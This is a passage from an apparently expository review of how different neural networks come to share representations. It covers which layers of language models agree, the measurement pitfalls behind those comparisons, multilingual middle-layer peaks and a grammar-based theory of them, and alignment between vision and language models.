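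To check whether the shared distinctions include kinds of objects, researchers could train several networks on Yang and colleagues' five merged labels and see whether they separate each pair of original classes in the same way. If two networks each recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy, they would agree on at least 86% of the test images, including on distinctions missing from their training labels.

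## Which layers of different language models agree most

Layers of different language models tend to match at similar relative depths, but studies disagree about where they match best. Some found the highest similarity in the middle of the network, others found it nearer the end, and one found it nearly equal throughout. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. Some used the activations for the last token of each text, others used an average over all its tokens, and two looked at individual features or at a layer's effect on the output.

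### A shared sequence of representations

Wolfram and Schein compared 24 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from five developers, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They scored each pair of layers by neighbour overlap on 2,048 web texts, with k = 10.

One of the texts is an article about ice climbing. Seven of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (which has 32 layers) and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (which has 42). Two random lists of ten would share about 0.05 texts on average. The neighbours had little to do with climbing, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Near the end of the models, Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six neighbours. None of the ten neighbours at Llama's layer 30 were among the ten at its layer 10, and Wolfram and Schein found no superficial property that linked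 the new ones.

The wider comparison showed the same pattern in all 276 pairs of models, with layers at corresponding depths more similar on average than other layers. Neighbouring layers within a model are alike because each layer adds an update to a running total, so a few chance matches could in principle produce a diagonal of high scores in the grid comparing two models' layers. To test this, Wolfram and Schein cut each grid into small blocks and reassembled the blocks at random 100,000 times. For every pair, the diagonal pattern was stronger in the original grid than in the shuffled ones, with a p-value of at most 0.005.

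Independently trained models therefore seem to pass through a similar sequence of representations, stretched or squeezed to fit the number of layers. The correspondence is only approximate. In the climbing example, layer 10 of Llama is 31% of the way through the model and layer 20 of Gemma is 48%. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B with the much smaller Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one. The late layers all resembled each other, so their order mattered less.

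Early, middle and late layers were about equally similar to their best matches in another model. Similarity also stayed high throughout the Pythia copies that Kapoor and colleagues trained from different seeds. However, a 2020 comparison of older language models by John Wu and colleagues found more similarity in early layers.

This flat profile depends on the texts. Wolfram and Schein also gave the models random strings of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks. The early and late layers of different models still agreed on the nearest neighbours, mostly by grouping strings that ended in the same few characters, but the middle layers did not. The diagonal also disappeared, since any early or late layer matched any other. In another test, they compared Gemma-2-9B with a version that Google had trained to follow instructions. The two were similar at every depth on web text, but their late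 layers were much less similar on prompts that contained instructions.

The 24 models are not all independent, because some are instruction-tuned versions of others. That can't explain the diagonal, which also appeared between models from different companies. The Twitter example is a more important qualification for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it shows that two models can share most of a text's neighbours because of how the text ends.

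### Last token or average token

Two studies found almost opposite patterns in how agreement between models varies with depth. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 test questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and later to two larger ones. They compared the activations at the last token of each question using CKA. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, gave two sets of 160 short texts to five small models. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each text, then correlated the distances between texts in one model with those in another.

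| Depth | Usama and Chang (last token, CKA) | Gabriel and colleagues (average token, correlation of distances) |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.000 | 0.90 and 0.93 |
| Middle layers | 0.944 | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| Deep or final layers | 0.917 | 0.64 and 0.65 |

The embeddings are the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Averaging them over each text makes high agreement between models almost automatic, because two texts that share many words have similar averages whatever vectors a model uses for those words. Gabriel and colleagues therefore don't count this agreement as evidence that the models process text alike.

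Usama and Chang attribute their score of zero to the models' different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. But different tokenizers did not prevent high agreement in the other study. More likely, the questions all ended in the same way, for example with the word "Answer:". The last token would then have the same embedding for every question, and CKA, which subtracts the average, would have nothing left to compare. The score would rise as soon as the first layers brought in information from earlier tokens, so the climb from 0 to 0.944 is weak evidence of how similar the models' embeddings are.

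The other study's low scores in the middle layers may also come partly from averaging activations across tokens. In the four transformers that Gabriel and colleagues examined, two principal components held 98% to 99.8% of the variance across the middle layers. In three of these models, the first token always had the largest activations in the text. If its activations are 100 times as large as those of the other tokens, it contributes at least 11 times as much to the average of a ten-token text as the other nine tokens combined. The average then mainly reflects a token that has little to do with the meaning of the text. Using only the last token's activations avoids this problem.

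A second test suggests that the middle layers have more in common than their distances imply. Gabriel and colleagues fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, then checked whether each held-out text landed closest to its own counterpart among 32 candidates. In the middle layers, 56% to 67% of texts did, compared with 3% by chance. When they rotated all five models into a common space, only 26% to 40% did. The shared information probably lay in directions with little variance, which a linear map can enlarge but a rotation can't. At the final layer the rotation did better, matching 91% of texts compared with 82% for the linear map.

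The fifth model, Mamba, has a different architecture from the four transformers, and its variance was not concentrated in the middle layers. Three-quarters of the way through the models, Mamba's nearest neighbours matched the transformers' about as well as the transformers' matched each other. At the final layer, Mamba's matched clearly less well. Three of the transformers changed their representations sharply at the final layer, in partly similar ways, which raised the agreement among them. The final-layer peak may therefore be partly specific to transformers.

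### The baseline from untrained models

The score of 0.944 in the middle layers is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because untrained models can also score highly. Usama and Chang gave the same questions to untrained copies with random weights. These copies had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

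An untrained model assigns each token a random vector and mixes these vectors as it processes text. Two questions that share many tokens will usually get similar representations, whatever those vectors are. Untrained models can therefore agree closely about which questions use the same words without representing their meaning. Random filters can likewise produce similarity in the earliest layers of vision networks without training, although Kapoor and colleagues found that training raised the similarity of vision networks overall.

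Usama and Chang conclude that training makes initially similar language models diverge. This is true of the average scores, but trained models may be similar for a different reason than untrained ones. If training replaces agreement about shared words with partial agreement about meaning, the score can fall even as the agreement becomes more interesting. CKA alone can't distinguish these two kinds of agreement.

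The result means that 0.944 can't be treated as the amount of similarity the models learned. It doesn't show whether training raised or lowered similarity in the middle layers, because 0.864 and 0.612 are overall averages. Determining that would require the untrained models' scores at each depth, and without those scores the claim that trained models converge most in the middle has no baseline.

Usama and Chang also divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models read a question in similar ways but answer it in different ways. The 0.274 figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 they report for deep layers, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

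Late-layer similarity also depended on the questions the models received. CKA was 0.897 for questions that at most four of the 14 models answered correctly and 0.830 for those that at least ten answered correctly. The difference was absent in early layers and largest about nine-tenths of the way through. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones. If similarity came from a shared and accurate picture of the world, one would expect models to be more alike when they got the answer right, but in the other subjects they were not.

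### Distant texts and nearby texts

CKA mainly reflects pairs of texts that are far apart, while neighbour overlap reflects only pairs that are close together. To measure how much this matters within a single kind of score, Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, ranked the distances between all pairs of texts in each of 16 models and correlated the ranks between models, mainly for the next-to-last layer. They then repeated the calculation using only pairs that were close together in at least one of the two models being compared.

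Over all pairs of web texts, the correlation was about 0.53. It fell to about 0.31 within neighbourhoods containing each text's nearest 20% of other texts, and to about 0.10 within those containing the nearest 0.5%. Some of this decline may be statistical, because nearby pairs have similar distances, so a small disagreement can greatly change their ranks. But the decline also fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that models can share neighbours while placing them at different distances.

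A comparison of broad topics might therefore show a peak at one depth while a comparison of close neighbours shows none. This may be why Wolfram and Schein's neighbour overlap was flat while Usama and Chang's CKA rose and fell.

Wu and Khosla also tested which differences between sentences the models agreed on. They built groups of 50 sentences that shared one property and measured the correlation of distances within each group. For sentences with the same meaning but different wording and grammar, the correlation averaged 0.50, close to the 0.48 for a varied set. For sentences with the same grammatical structure but different meanings, it was 0.33, and this group scored lowest at every depth.

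The lower score of the last group, whose sentences differ in meaning but not in structure, suggests that differences in form contribute to the agreement on ordinary text. If shared representations were mainly about meaning, this group might be expected to score well. But the two kinds of group also differ in other ways, such as how far apart their sentences are, so the comparison does not completely separate meaning from form.

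### Matching individual features

The studies so far compared whole layers, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, tried to compare separate features in two of Google's language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations x into features f and then reconstructs them:

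f = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = W′f.

Here W, W′ and b contain learned weights, and σ is a function that can set weak responses to zero. Training lowers the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and penalises active features, so that most entries of f are zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each active feature has a single meaning, such as "a word for an emotion".

For each pair of layers, Son and colleagues matched every feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then measured how similarly the matched features' directions were arranged in the two models. Layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one matched best, scoring 0.73 on SVCCA, a version of CCA that first discards minor directions. These layers are 54% and 45% of the way through their models. Early layers scored about 0.35, and layer 39 of the larger model, near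 its end, averaged 0.37. Features matched at random scored below 0.04. A comparison of the distances between directions also peaked in the middle layers, but at only 0.22.

The activations of the matched features showed a different pattern. After Son and colleagues removed features for things like punctuation, the average correlation between activations rose to as much as 0.74, and some of the highest values came from pairs of early layers and pairs of late layers. These included layer 2 of both models, layer 6 of both models, and layer 22 of the smaller model with layer 39 of the larger one.

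Both results can be true, because activations show when a feature responds and directions show how it relates to other features. Suppose two models each have one feature for "Monday" and another for "Tuesday". Each feature could respond to the same tokens in both models, giving a correlation near 1. But the two directions might be close together in one model and perpendicular in the other, so SVCCA or a comparison of distances could find less agreement. Early and late layers deal more directly with particular tokens, so it makes sense that their features would respond to the same tokens even if the models arranged those features differently.

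The evidence for a middle peak therefore concerns how features are arranged. It also comes from two models in one family, and matching each feature with its best available partner raises the average correlation. Son and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same peak between two small Pythia models, but those also belong to one family.

### Directions that promote a word

Two models might represent a text alike but use that representation differently in later layers. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how layers affect the models' output. For each word, they found the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word.

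At the output, a language model scores a word t by multiplying the final activations by a list of weights u_t and adding up the products. To find the corresponding direction in an earlier layer ℓ, Murphy and Brostow measured how a small change in each activation there alters each final activation. They averaged these effects over many texts and put them in a table J_ℓ, called a Jacobian. The direction that promotes word t is

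v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t.

Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and the rest of the model turns them into final activations of 2a and a + b. If the output weights for "dog" are (1, 1), its score is 2a + (a + b) = 3a + b, so the direction for "dog" in the earlier layer is (3, 1). Increasing a raises the score three times as much as increasing b by the same amount.

Murphy and Brostow calculated these directions for 1,456 English words in 23 models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they made a table of how similar the directions were for every pair of words, then used unbiased CKA to compare the tables across 207 pairs of models from different families.

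| Directions compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| First block | 0.50 |
| Layers from 60% to 87% of the way through | about 0.78 |
| Output weights only | 0.64 |
| Late layers, with randomised blocks but trained output weights | 0.57 |
| Late layers, with words shuffled | 0.002 |

In this comparison, agreement rises through the middle layers and levels off in the later ones. Models already arrange words similarly in their output weights, before any other layer is involved, so the agreement there, 0.64, is an essential baseline. Only the rise from 0.64 to 0.78 can count as agreement beyond the output weights. Agreement at the first block is below the baseline, so tracing the output weights back to the start of the model makes the directions less alike. This may be because J_ℓ is a linear average, which is probably a worse approximation when more layers lie between ℓ and the output.

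In the last layer, nothing remains between the activations and the output weights, so by definition v_t equals u_t and agreement must return to 0.64. Agreement therefore rises, levels off and falls again across the layers, although the plateau comes later than in the comparison of Gemma features.

Randomising the blocks of ten models while keeping their output weights gave an agreement score of 0.57, so the later layers' high agreement depends on training. Usama and Chang, by contrast, found that untrained models agreed more than trained ones. The difference is understandable, since two models that read the same words can agree about their inputs without training, but they must learn something about how to produce "dog" before they can agree about which directions lead to it. Murphy and Brostow also removed the part of the agreement that word co-occurrence statistics could explain, which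 lowered the late-layer score only from 0.78 to 0.72.

One test of whether the directions have the same effect in different models used a rotation fitted on 6,000 words to carry the directions for 300 other words from one model to another. Adding such a direction to a model's activations promotes the intended word and, to a lesser extent, related words. The direction for "dog" should promote "puppy" more than "carburetor". These side effects on other words correlated with those of the receiving model's own directions at 0.78 when the rotated directions were added about halfway through the model, and at 0.72 in late layers, even though CKA was just as high in the late layers.

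Directions from a text-only model also worked in models that process images. They could change which object a vision-language model reported in a photograph. They could also raise the score of the intended class in image classifiers trained without text, but only by about 23% as much as the classifier's own directions.

The method covers single words and their average effect across many texts. It shows that later layers of different models relate words to each other in similar ways when they act on the output, but it doesn't show that the models represent a particular sentence in the same way.

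### Useful layers and shared layers

The idea that language models agree most in the middle is plausible partly because a separate study found the middle layers especially useful. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used activations from every layer of several language models for 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

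This result comes from comparing layers within one model. Suppose a middle layer in one model recognises complaints by their angry vocabulary, while the corresponding layer in another recognises them by requests for a refund. Both layers could classify customer reviews well, but they would differ in which reviews they represent as alike. Similarly, Zhang and Bottou trained ImageNet networks from different seeds, and each network contained useful features that others lacked.

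Layers can also agree without being useful. On Wolfram and Schein's random strings, early and late layers of different models agreed because they grouped strings by their last characters, which would help with few tasks. Token embeddings can reach a similarity of 0.90 because texts share words. If layers at one depth scored high on both similarity and usefulness, the two scores would therefore need separate explanations, unless there was evidence that the same features produced both.

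The finding that middle layers are the most useful doesn't hold for most of the vision transformers that Skean and colleagues tested. Four of the five became steadily more accurate towards their final layers. The exception, whose middle layers were the most useful, learned to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 brain-imaging studies, also treats the advantage of intermediate layers and the convergence of different models as separate hypotheses.

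## Why agreement can peak in the middle layers

A sentence and its translation have the same content but few words in common. If a model places the same sentences near each other in English and in Hungarian, shared vocabulary is unlikely to be the main reason. This kind of similarity is usually highest in the middle layers of multilingual language models, and a theory from October 2026 offers an explanation.

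### Similarity between translated sentences

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, gave the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 between 1,000 and 3,000 pairs of sentences from novels. Each pair had one sentence in English and the other in Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch or Hungarian. They averaged the activations of 20 tokens near the end of each sentence and computed the information imbalance between the two languages, where a lower score means greater similarity. The score was lowest in the central layers for all six language pairs. When they shuffled the sentence pairs, the score was about 1 at every layer, which is the value for unrelated representations.

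Some measures exaggerate this pattern. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four 24-layer models on English and Finnish. Translations had a high cosine similarity in the middle layers, but so did unrelated sentences, because the models placed all their representations in a small region. A version of CCA gave better evidence, because its scores for translations were well above those for shuffled pairs or an untrained model. The translation scores rose to about 0.7 in the middle layers and stayed there until layer 22. The model trained without paired translations scored about as high as the other three.

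Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) also found in *LinguaMap* that similarity rose early, stayed high and fell in the final layers. They then retrained only the final layers of two models, about 3% to 5% of the weights, which was enough to make the models answer in the requested language over 98% of the time.

### A grammar with a shared top

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains the middle peak with two artificial languages. Each sentence is generated as a tree. A rule replaces the single symbol at the top with two others, further rules replace each of those with two more, and this continues down to the bottom row, which contains the sentence's tokens. The languages share the rules for the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels, which stand for vocabulary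 and low-level grammar. To make a translation pair, the researchers generate the upper part of a tree once and complete it separately in each language.

A model reads the first few tokens and must predict the next one. For sentences built this way, the best predictor is belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up the tree and back down. Suppose symbol A can become "ka lo" or "ka mi", symbol B can become "ka re" or "su lo", and the model has just read "ka". Both of A's rules start with "ka" but only one of B's does, so on the way up this token favours A by 2 to 1. On the way down, suppose the rest of the context makes A 90% likely and B 10%. The candidates "lo", "mi" and "re" then have weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, or probabilities of about 47%, 47% and 5%. The other language might write A and B with entirely different tokens, but a model reading the translation could still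 give A a probability of 90%.

Doshi and colleagues assume that each layer of a network carries out one step of this algorithm. A tree with L levels of rules takes L − 1 steps up and L steps down, or 2L − 1 in total. If L is 4, the levels of symbols run from 0 (the tokens) to 4 (the top). If the languages differ in the two lowest levels of rules, their symbols are different at levels 0 and 1 and the same from level 2 up.

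| Step | What the network infers | Same symbols in both languages? | Shared part of the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1, going up | No | 0% |
| 2 | Level 2, going up | Yes | 50% |
| 3 | Level 3, going up | Yes | 67% |
| 4 | Level 3, going down | Yes | 69% |
| 5 | Level 2, going down | Yes | 57% |
| 6 | Level 1, going down | No | 6% |
| 7 | The next token | No | under 2% |

Steps 2 to 5 deal with shared levels, while steps 1, 6 and 7 are specific to one language. The last column shows how much of each layer's variance the languages would share if every belief varied equally. This share stays well below 100% even in the middle, because the network uses its level-1 belief from step 1 again at step 6 and has to carry it through the layers between. The calculation also halves each upward belief at the step that uses it and at every later step. Doshi and colleagues adopted this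 rate because it fitted trained networks better than deleting beliefs immediately after use.

### Tests on artificial and natural languages

Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on languages of this kind, with 16 tokens per sentence. On new translation pairs, similarity was low near the input, highest in the middle and low near the output, much as belief propagation predicts. Similarity was weaker when the languages differed in more levels. With too little training data, the transformers learned only the lower rules and showed hardly any similarity.

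The profile was much the same when one transformer learned only the first language and another learned only the second. Neither model could convert its input into another language, so the middle peak doesn't depend on such a conversion. A multilingual model, however, might convert everything into its dominant language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that, between layers 17 and 31, a model's representations were closer to an English token than to its Chinese equivalent.

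The position of the peak depended on the training data. In the main experiments, each language-specific part of a sentence had a 10% chance of appearing in the other language, a form of code-switching. Without code-switching, the transformers tended to learn a shortcut that climbs the tree and then predicts the token in a single final step, and similarity peaked in the next-to-last layer. A shared hierarchy is therefore not enough to put the peak in the middle. Doshi and colleagues argue that the shortcut wouldn't work for natural language, because it requires knowing the shape of the tree in advance. To support this, they trained transformers on grammars in which a symbol could become either two or three others, and similarity peaked at an intermediate layer.

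OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, showed a similar rise and fall on English and Polish sentences, but only the shape of the curve can be compared with the theory. Nobody knows how many levels English has or how many it shares with Polish, so the theory can't predict how high the peak should be or in which layer it should occur. The middle peak in natural languages was also well known before Doshi and colleagues built the theory to explain it.

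They therefore tested a new prediction. A layer holds old beliefs that it copied from the layer before, along with one new belief. Fitting a linear map from each layer to the next and subtracting its prediction should remove most of the old ones. For layer k with activations h_k, the remainder is

r_k = h_k − (h_{k−1} W_k + b_k),

where W_k and b_k are the fitted weights and constants. In the example, layer 2 holds beliefs about levels 1 and 2. The level-1 belief is a copy, so subtraction leaves mainly the shared level-2 belief, and similarity should rise. At step 6 the copies include the last traces of shared content, so subtraction should lower similarity there.

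Both effects appeared in the artificial languages. In OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, subtraction increased similarity across most layers for English–Polish and English–Romanian sentences from the European Parliament. This increase is the best evidence for the theory, because it did not follow from the known middle peak. It supports the idea that these models compute shared content while also carrying language-specific details. It is weaker evidence for the tree, because a network that computed meaning gradually by some other method could produce the same result.

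### Shared neighbourhoods and shared coordinates

Sentences can have the same neighbours in two languages even if a model stores each language in different coordinates. For example, a model might represent three English sentences as (1, 0, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and their Polish translations as (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The distances among the Polish sentences are the same as those among the English ones, so any measure based on neighbours gives a perfect score. But a classifier trained on the English sentences to use the first number would fail on the Polish ones, where that number is always zero.

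Doshi and colleagues tested for shared coordinates by training linear classifiers to identify a shared symbol from one language's representations, then applying them to the other language. Without code-switching, the classifiers transferred poorly however much data the transformer had seen, even though the neighbourhoods were similar. With code-switching, they worked once the transformer's training set was large enough, and the number of sentences needed was roughly inversely proportional to the amount of code-switching.

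Models trained on natural languages seem to need less help. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) found that jointly trained models could place several languages in a single space even without shared words or other anchor points. In Leino and Tiedemann's model without paired translations, close to 60% of the neurons in the most language-neutral layers barely distinguished English from Finnish. Ordinary web text contains foreign names and quotations, which may have some of the same effect as code-switching. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that classifiers that estimated a problem's difficulty transferred best across languages in early-to-middle layers.

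Nothing in training makes separately trained models use the same coordinates, but their representations can still share a geometry. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language and found that a rotation was enough to transfer factual content from one model to another.

### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that the upper levels are shared. Doshi and colleagues wrote the same upper rules into both artificial languages, so their experiments show how shared structure would appear inside a network but don't show that the world contains any. Translated texts easily satisfy the assumption because translators preserve content on purpose. The theory also doesn't specify what the shared levels represent. They could be physical objects and events, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would suggest, or conventions of storytelling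 and argument that people have passed from one language to another.

Doshi and colleagues suggest that the same account could cover pairs of images and captions, with pixels and words as two surface forms of one hierarchy. By the same reasoning, if two sources of data shared their lowest levels and differed higher up, the steps that handle shared symbols would be near the input and output. Agreement should therefore peak in the middle layers only when the data differ at the lowest levels and match at higher ones.

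### Colour words

Colour names don't follow the pattern. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave six models short descriptions of colours, such as "dark green", in several languages. They averaged each description's activations over its tokens and used CKA to compare the arrangement of the same colours across languages.

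| Model | Embeddings | Halfway | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

In every model, similarity for colour names was higher at the embeddings than halfway through or at the end. Loyola and colleagues suggest that early layers reflect word pieces and word associations that languages share, while later layers specialise in each language. This could explain why similarity falls towards the output, as it also does for sentences, but not why colour names lack the earlier rise that sentences show.

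One likely reason is length. A model needs several layers to work out how the words in a sentence combine to give its meaning, whereas "dark green" leaves little to infer. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) found something similar for individual tokens in *Beyond Linear Concepts*. They grouped token activations into clusters and measured how much more often English sentences and their Mandarin translations used the same clusters than shuffled pairs did. This difference peaked at layer 2 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layers 7 to 10 in three Qwen3 models, all within the first quarter of the network. By contrast, *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found that in a small BLOOM model, the neurons most responsive to an individual concept overlapped across languages mainly in layers 10 to 17.

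The high starting scores may also be partly automatic, like the embedding scores in Gabriel and colleagues' comparison of separate models, because averaged embeddings reflect shared words. "Dark green" and "dark blue" share a word, and so do "verde oscuro" and "azul oscuro" in Spanish. Testing untrained models on the same colour names would show how much of the 0.56 to 0.71 comes from this overlap.

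Averaging over tokens could also lower the scores in the middle layers, where the first token can dominate the average, especially in a phrase of two or three tokens. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) that this token's activations are enormous between roughly 20% and 85% of the way through a model. Acevedo and colleagues avoided this problem by using only tokens near the end of sentences at least 40 tokens long. The dip and partial recovery in Gemma-2-9B fit this explanation, but it can't fully account for the other models, whose scores recover little or not at all.

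The choice of CKA is a less likely cause of the middle-layer peak. When Acevedo and colleagues used averaged activations, CKA peaked in the middle layers, as the neighbour-based measures did, although it gave misleadingly high scores in early layers when they joined 20 tokens' activations end to end.

Loyola and colleagues also compared the models with a standard map of how people perceive colours. Most scores were between 0 and 0.2, but they peaked at 0.3 to 0.4 for English descriptions that included a basic colour word such as "green". The models' arrangements of colours therefore matched each other across languages better than they matched human perception, which suggests that much of what the languages share is how people talk about colours.

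## At what depth vision and language models agree

Most image models can't process text and most language models can't process images, so researchers compare them by giving the image model photographs and the language model their captions. Each photograph and its caption count as the same input, so the usual similarity measures apply.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this comparison to support their hypothesis that capable models converge whatever kind of data they learn from. They think this happens because images and texts are both records of one underlying reality. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall.

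### One score for each pair of models

Huh and colleagues measured neighbour overlap with k = 10 on 1,024 captioned photographs from Wikipedia. They compared each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the image model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. If a lighthouse photograph lies near photographs of a harbour and a ferry, and its caption lies near the captions of those photographs, the two lists share two entries. For the language model, they averaged activations over all the tokens in a caption because the last token alone gave no strong signal.

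Huh and colleagues didn't know in advance at which depth the models would agree, so they compared every layer of the vision model with every layer of the language model. They reported only the highest score for each pair of models, so the results don't show which layers agreed most. The scores rose as the language models got better at predicting text, but reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that means strong agreement obscured by noise or large differences still to explain.

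They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Imagine a world of separate events in which each event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. A contrastive learner, here one that learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs, gives observations a and b a dot product of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

plus a constant. Suppose dogs and leads each make up 10% of observations. Chance alone would put them together in 1% of pairs, so if the true figure is 5%, the dot product is log 5, or about 1.6. The captions for dogs and leads occur together exactly as often as the pictures do, so a learner that sees only captions also arrives at 1.6.

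Real photographs and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that words can't fully describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that no photograph conveys a belief in freedom of speech. They suggested that the information an image and its caption share limits how similar the two models' representations can be, and found that longer captions raised the similarity scores.

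### Late layers, but not the last

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, published the whole grid of scores rather than only its maximum. They used the same kind of Wikipedia pairs to compare DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, with the language model Qwen3-8B. Similarity appeared mainly in the later layers of both models. It peaked at 0.143, about 15 times the chance level, between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B.

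*With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) lists the best-matching layers for four other pairs of models. It also uses neighbour overlap, but with a different number of neighbours. The table shows all five results as relative depths.

| Image model | Layer | Relative depth | Language model | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 21 of 24 | 88% | Qwen3-8B | 30 of 36 | 83% |
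| ViT-G | 36 of 40 | 90% | Llama3-8B | 25 of 32 | 78% |
| ViT-G | 36 of 40 | 90% | Llama-13B | 29 of 40 | 73% |
| ViT-L | 22 of 24 | 92% | RoBERTa | 24 of 24 | 100% |
| ViT-G | 38 of 40 | 95% | RoBERTa | 24 of 24 | 100% |

Herbst and colleagues found that final layers never gave the highest score and sometimes scored far below the best layer. This makes sense for next-token models, because their last layers have to select particular words, which a photograph doesn't determine. RoBERTa seems to be an exception. It learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, but it also has to output words, so this explanation is incomplete.

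In image models, the best depth depends on the training objective. Acevedo and colleagues used pairs of photographs from the same ImageNet class to find the layers that best captured what a photograph shows. These were the final layers in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and the middle layers in the pixel-predicting iGPT, much as Mahaut and Baroni found. The same layers most closely matched DeepSeek-V3's representations of captions. The shared-grammar theory of translated sentences would predict the middle peak in iGPT.

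Even at the best depth, a vision model and a language model are much less alike than two models of the same kind. In Herbst and colleagues' Wikipedia comparison, two image models reached an overlap of 0.538 in their later layers. Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, a language model adapted for comparing texts, reached about 0.5 across many early and middle layers. The overlap between ordinary language models often peaked in later layers.

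Part of the gap comes from the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of what is visible. With the concise descriptions in the COCO dataset or the long, detailed ones in DOCCI, the overlap between separately trained image and language models rose above 0.3. That was higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text halves, which was 0.317 on COCO and 0.292 on DOCCI. OpenAI trained the two halves together to place each photograph near its own caption, which isn't quite the same as arranging photographs and captions in the same way. Another jointly trained model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, scored 0.407 on COCO and 0.445 on DOCCI.

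Herbst and colleagues also measured the overlap using only the leading principal components of each representation. About 100 components preserved most of the overlap, although the language models' layers had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. The overlap collapsed when they kept far fewer components. The models therefore share more than one or two broad contrasts, such as indoors versus outdoors, but what they share takes up a small part of each layer.

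### Early language layers match late vision layers

A second set of grids gives a different picture of the language models. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared the directions between inputs instead of their neighbours. They reduced each layer to its main dimensions, rescaled these to equal variance and rotated one model's representation to fit the other's. For inputs i and j, they then calculated

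cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ),

where a and b are the two models' representations. Suppose an image model places a dog at (1, 2) and a lorry at (4, 2), while a language model places their captions at (2, 7) and (5, 7). The positions differ, but in both models the step from dog to lorry is (3, 0), so the cosine is 1.

Across 25 image models and 19 language models, the average cosine similarity between an image model and a language model was 0.31 for individual photographs and captions, and 0.49 for whole concepts, each represented by the average of its examples. Networks with random weights scored close to zero. Nearly every layer of the language models matched the deep layers of the image models, and none matched the shallow layers.

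*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) found much the same asymmetry with linear regression on 1,000 COCO photographs. Similarity was highest in the middle to late layers of both kinds of model. But early language layers could predict late vision layers, while early vision layers predicted no language layer well.

The inputs probably explain much of this. A caption names the objects in the photograph. The average of the token embeddings for "a dog on a beach" already includes "dog" and "beach", which separates it from a caption about a lorry before the language model processes it. An image model starts from pixels and needs many layers to identify the same objects. Matching layers by relative depth would miss this similarity, because an early language layer and a late vision layer can both encode which objects are present.

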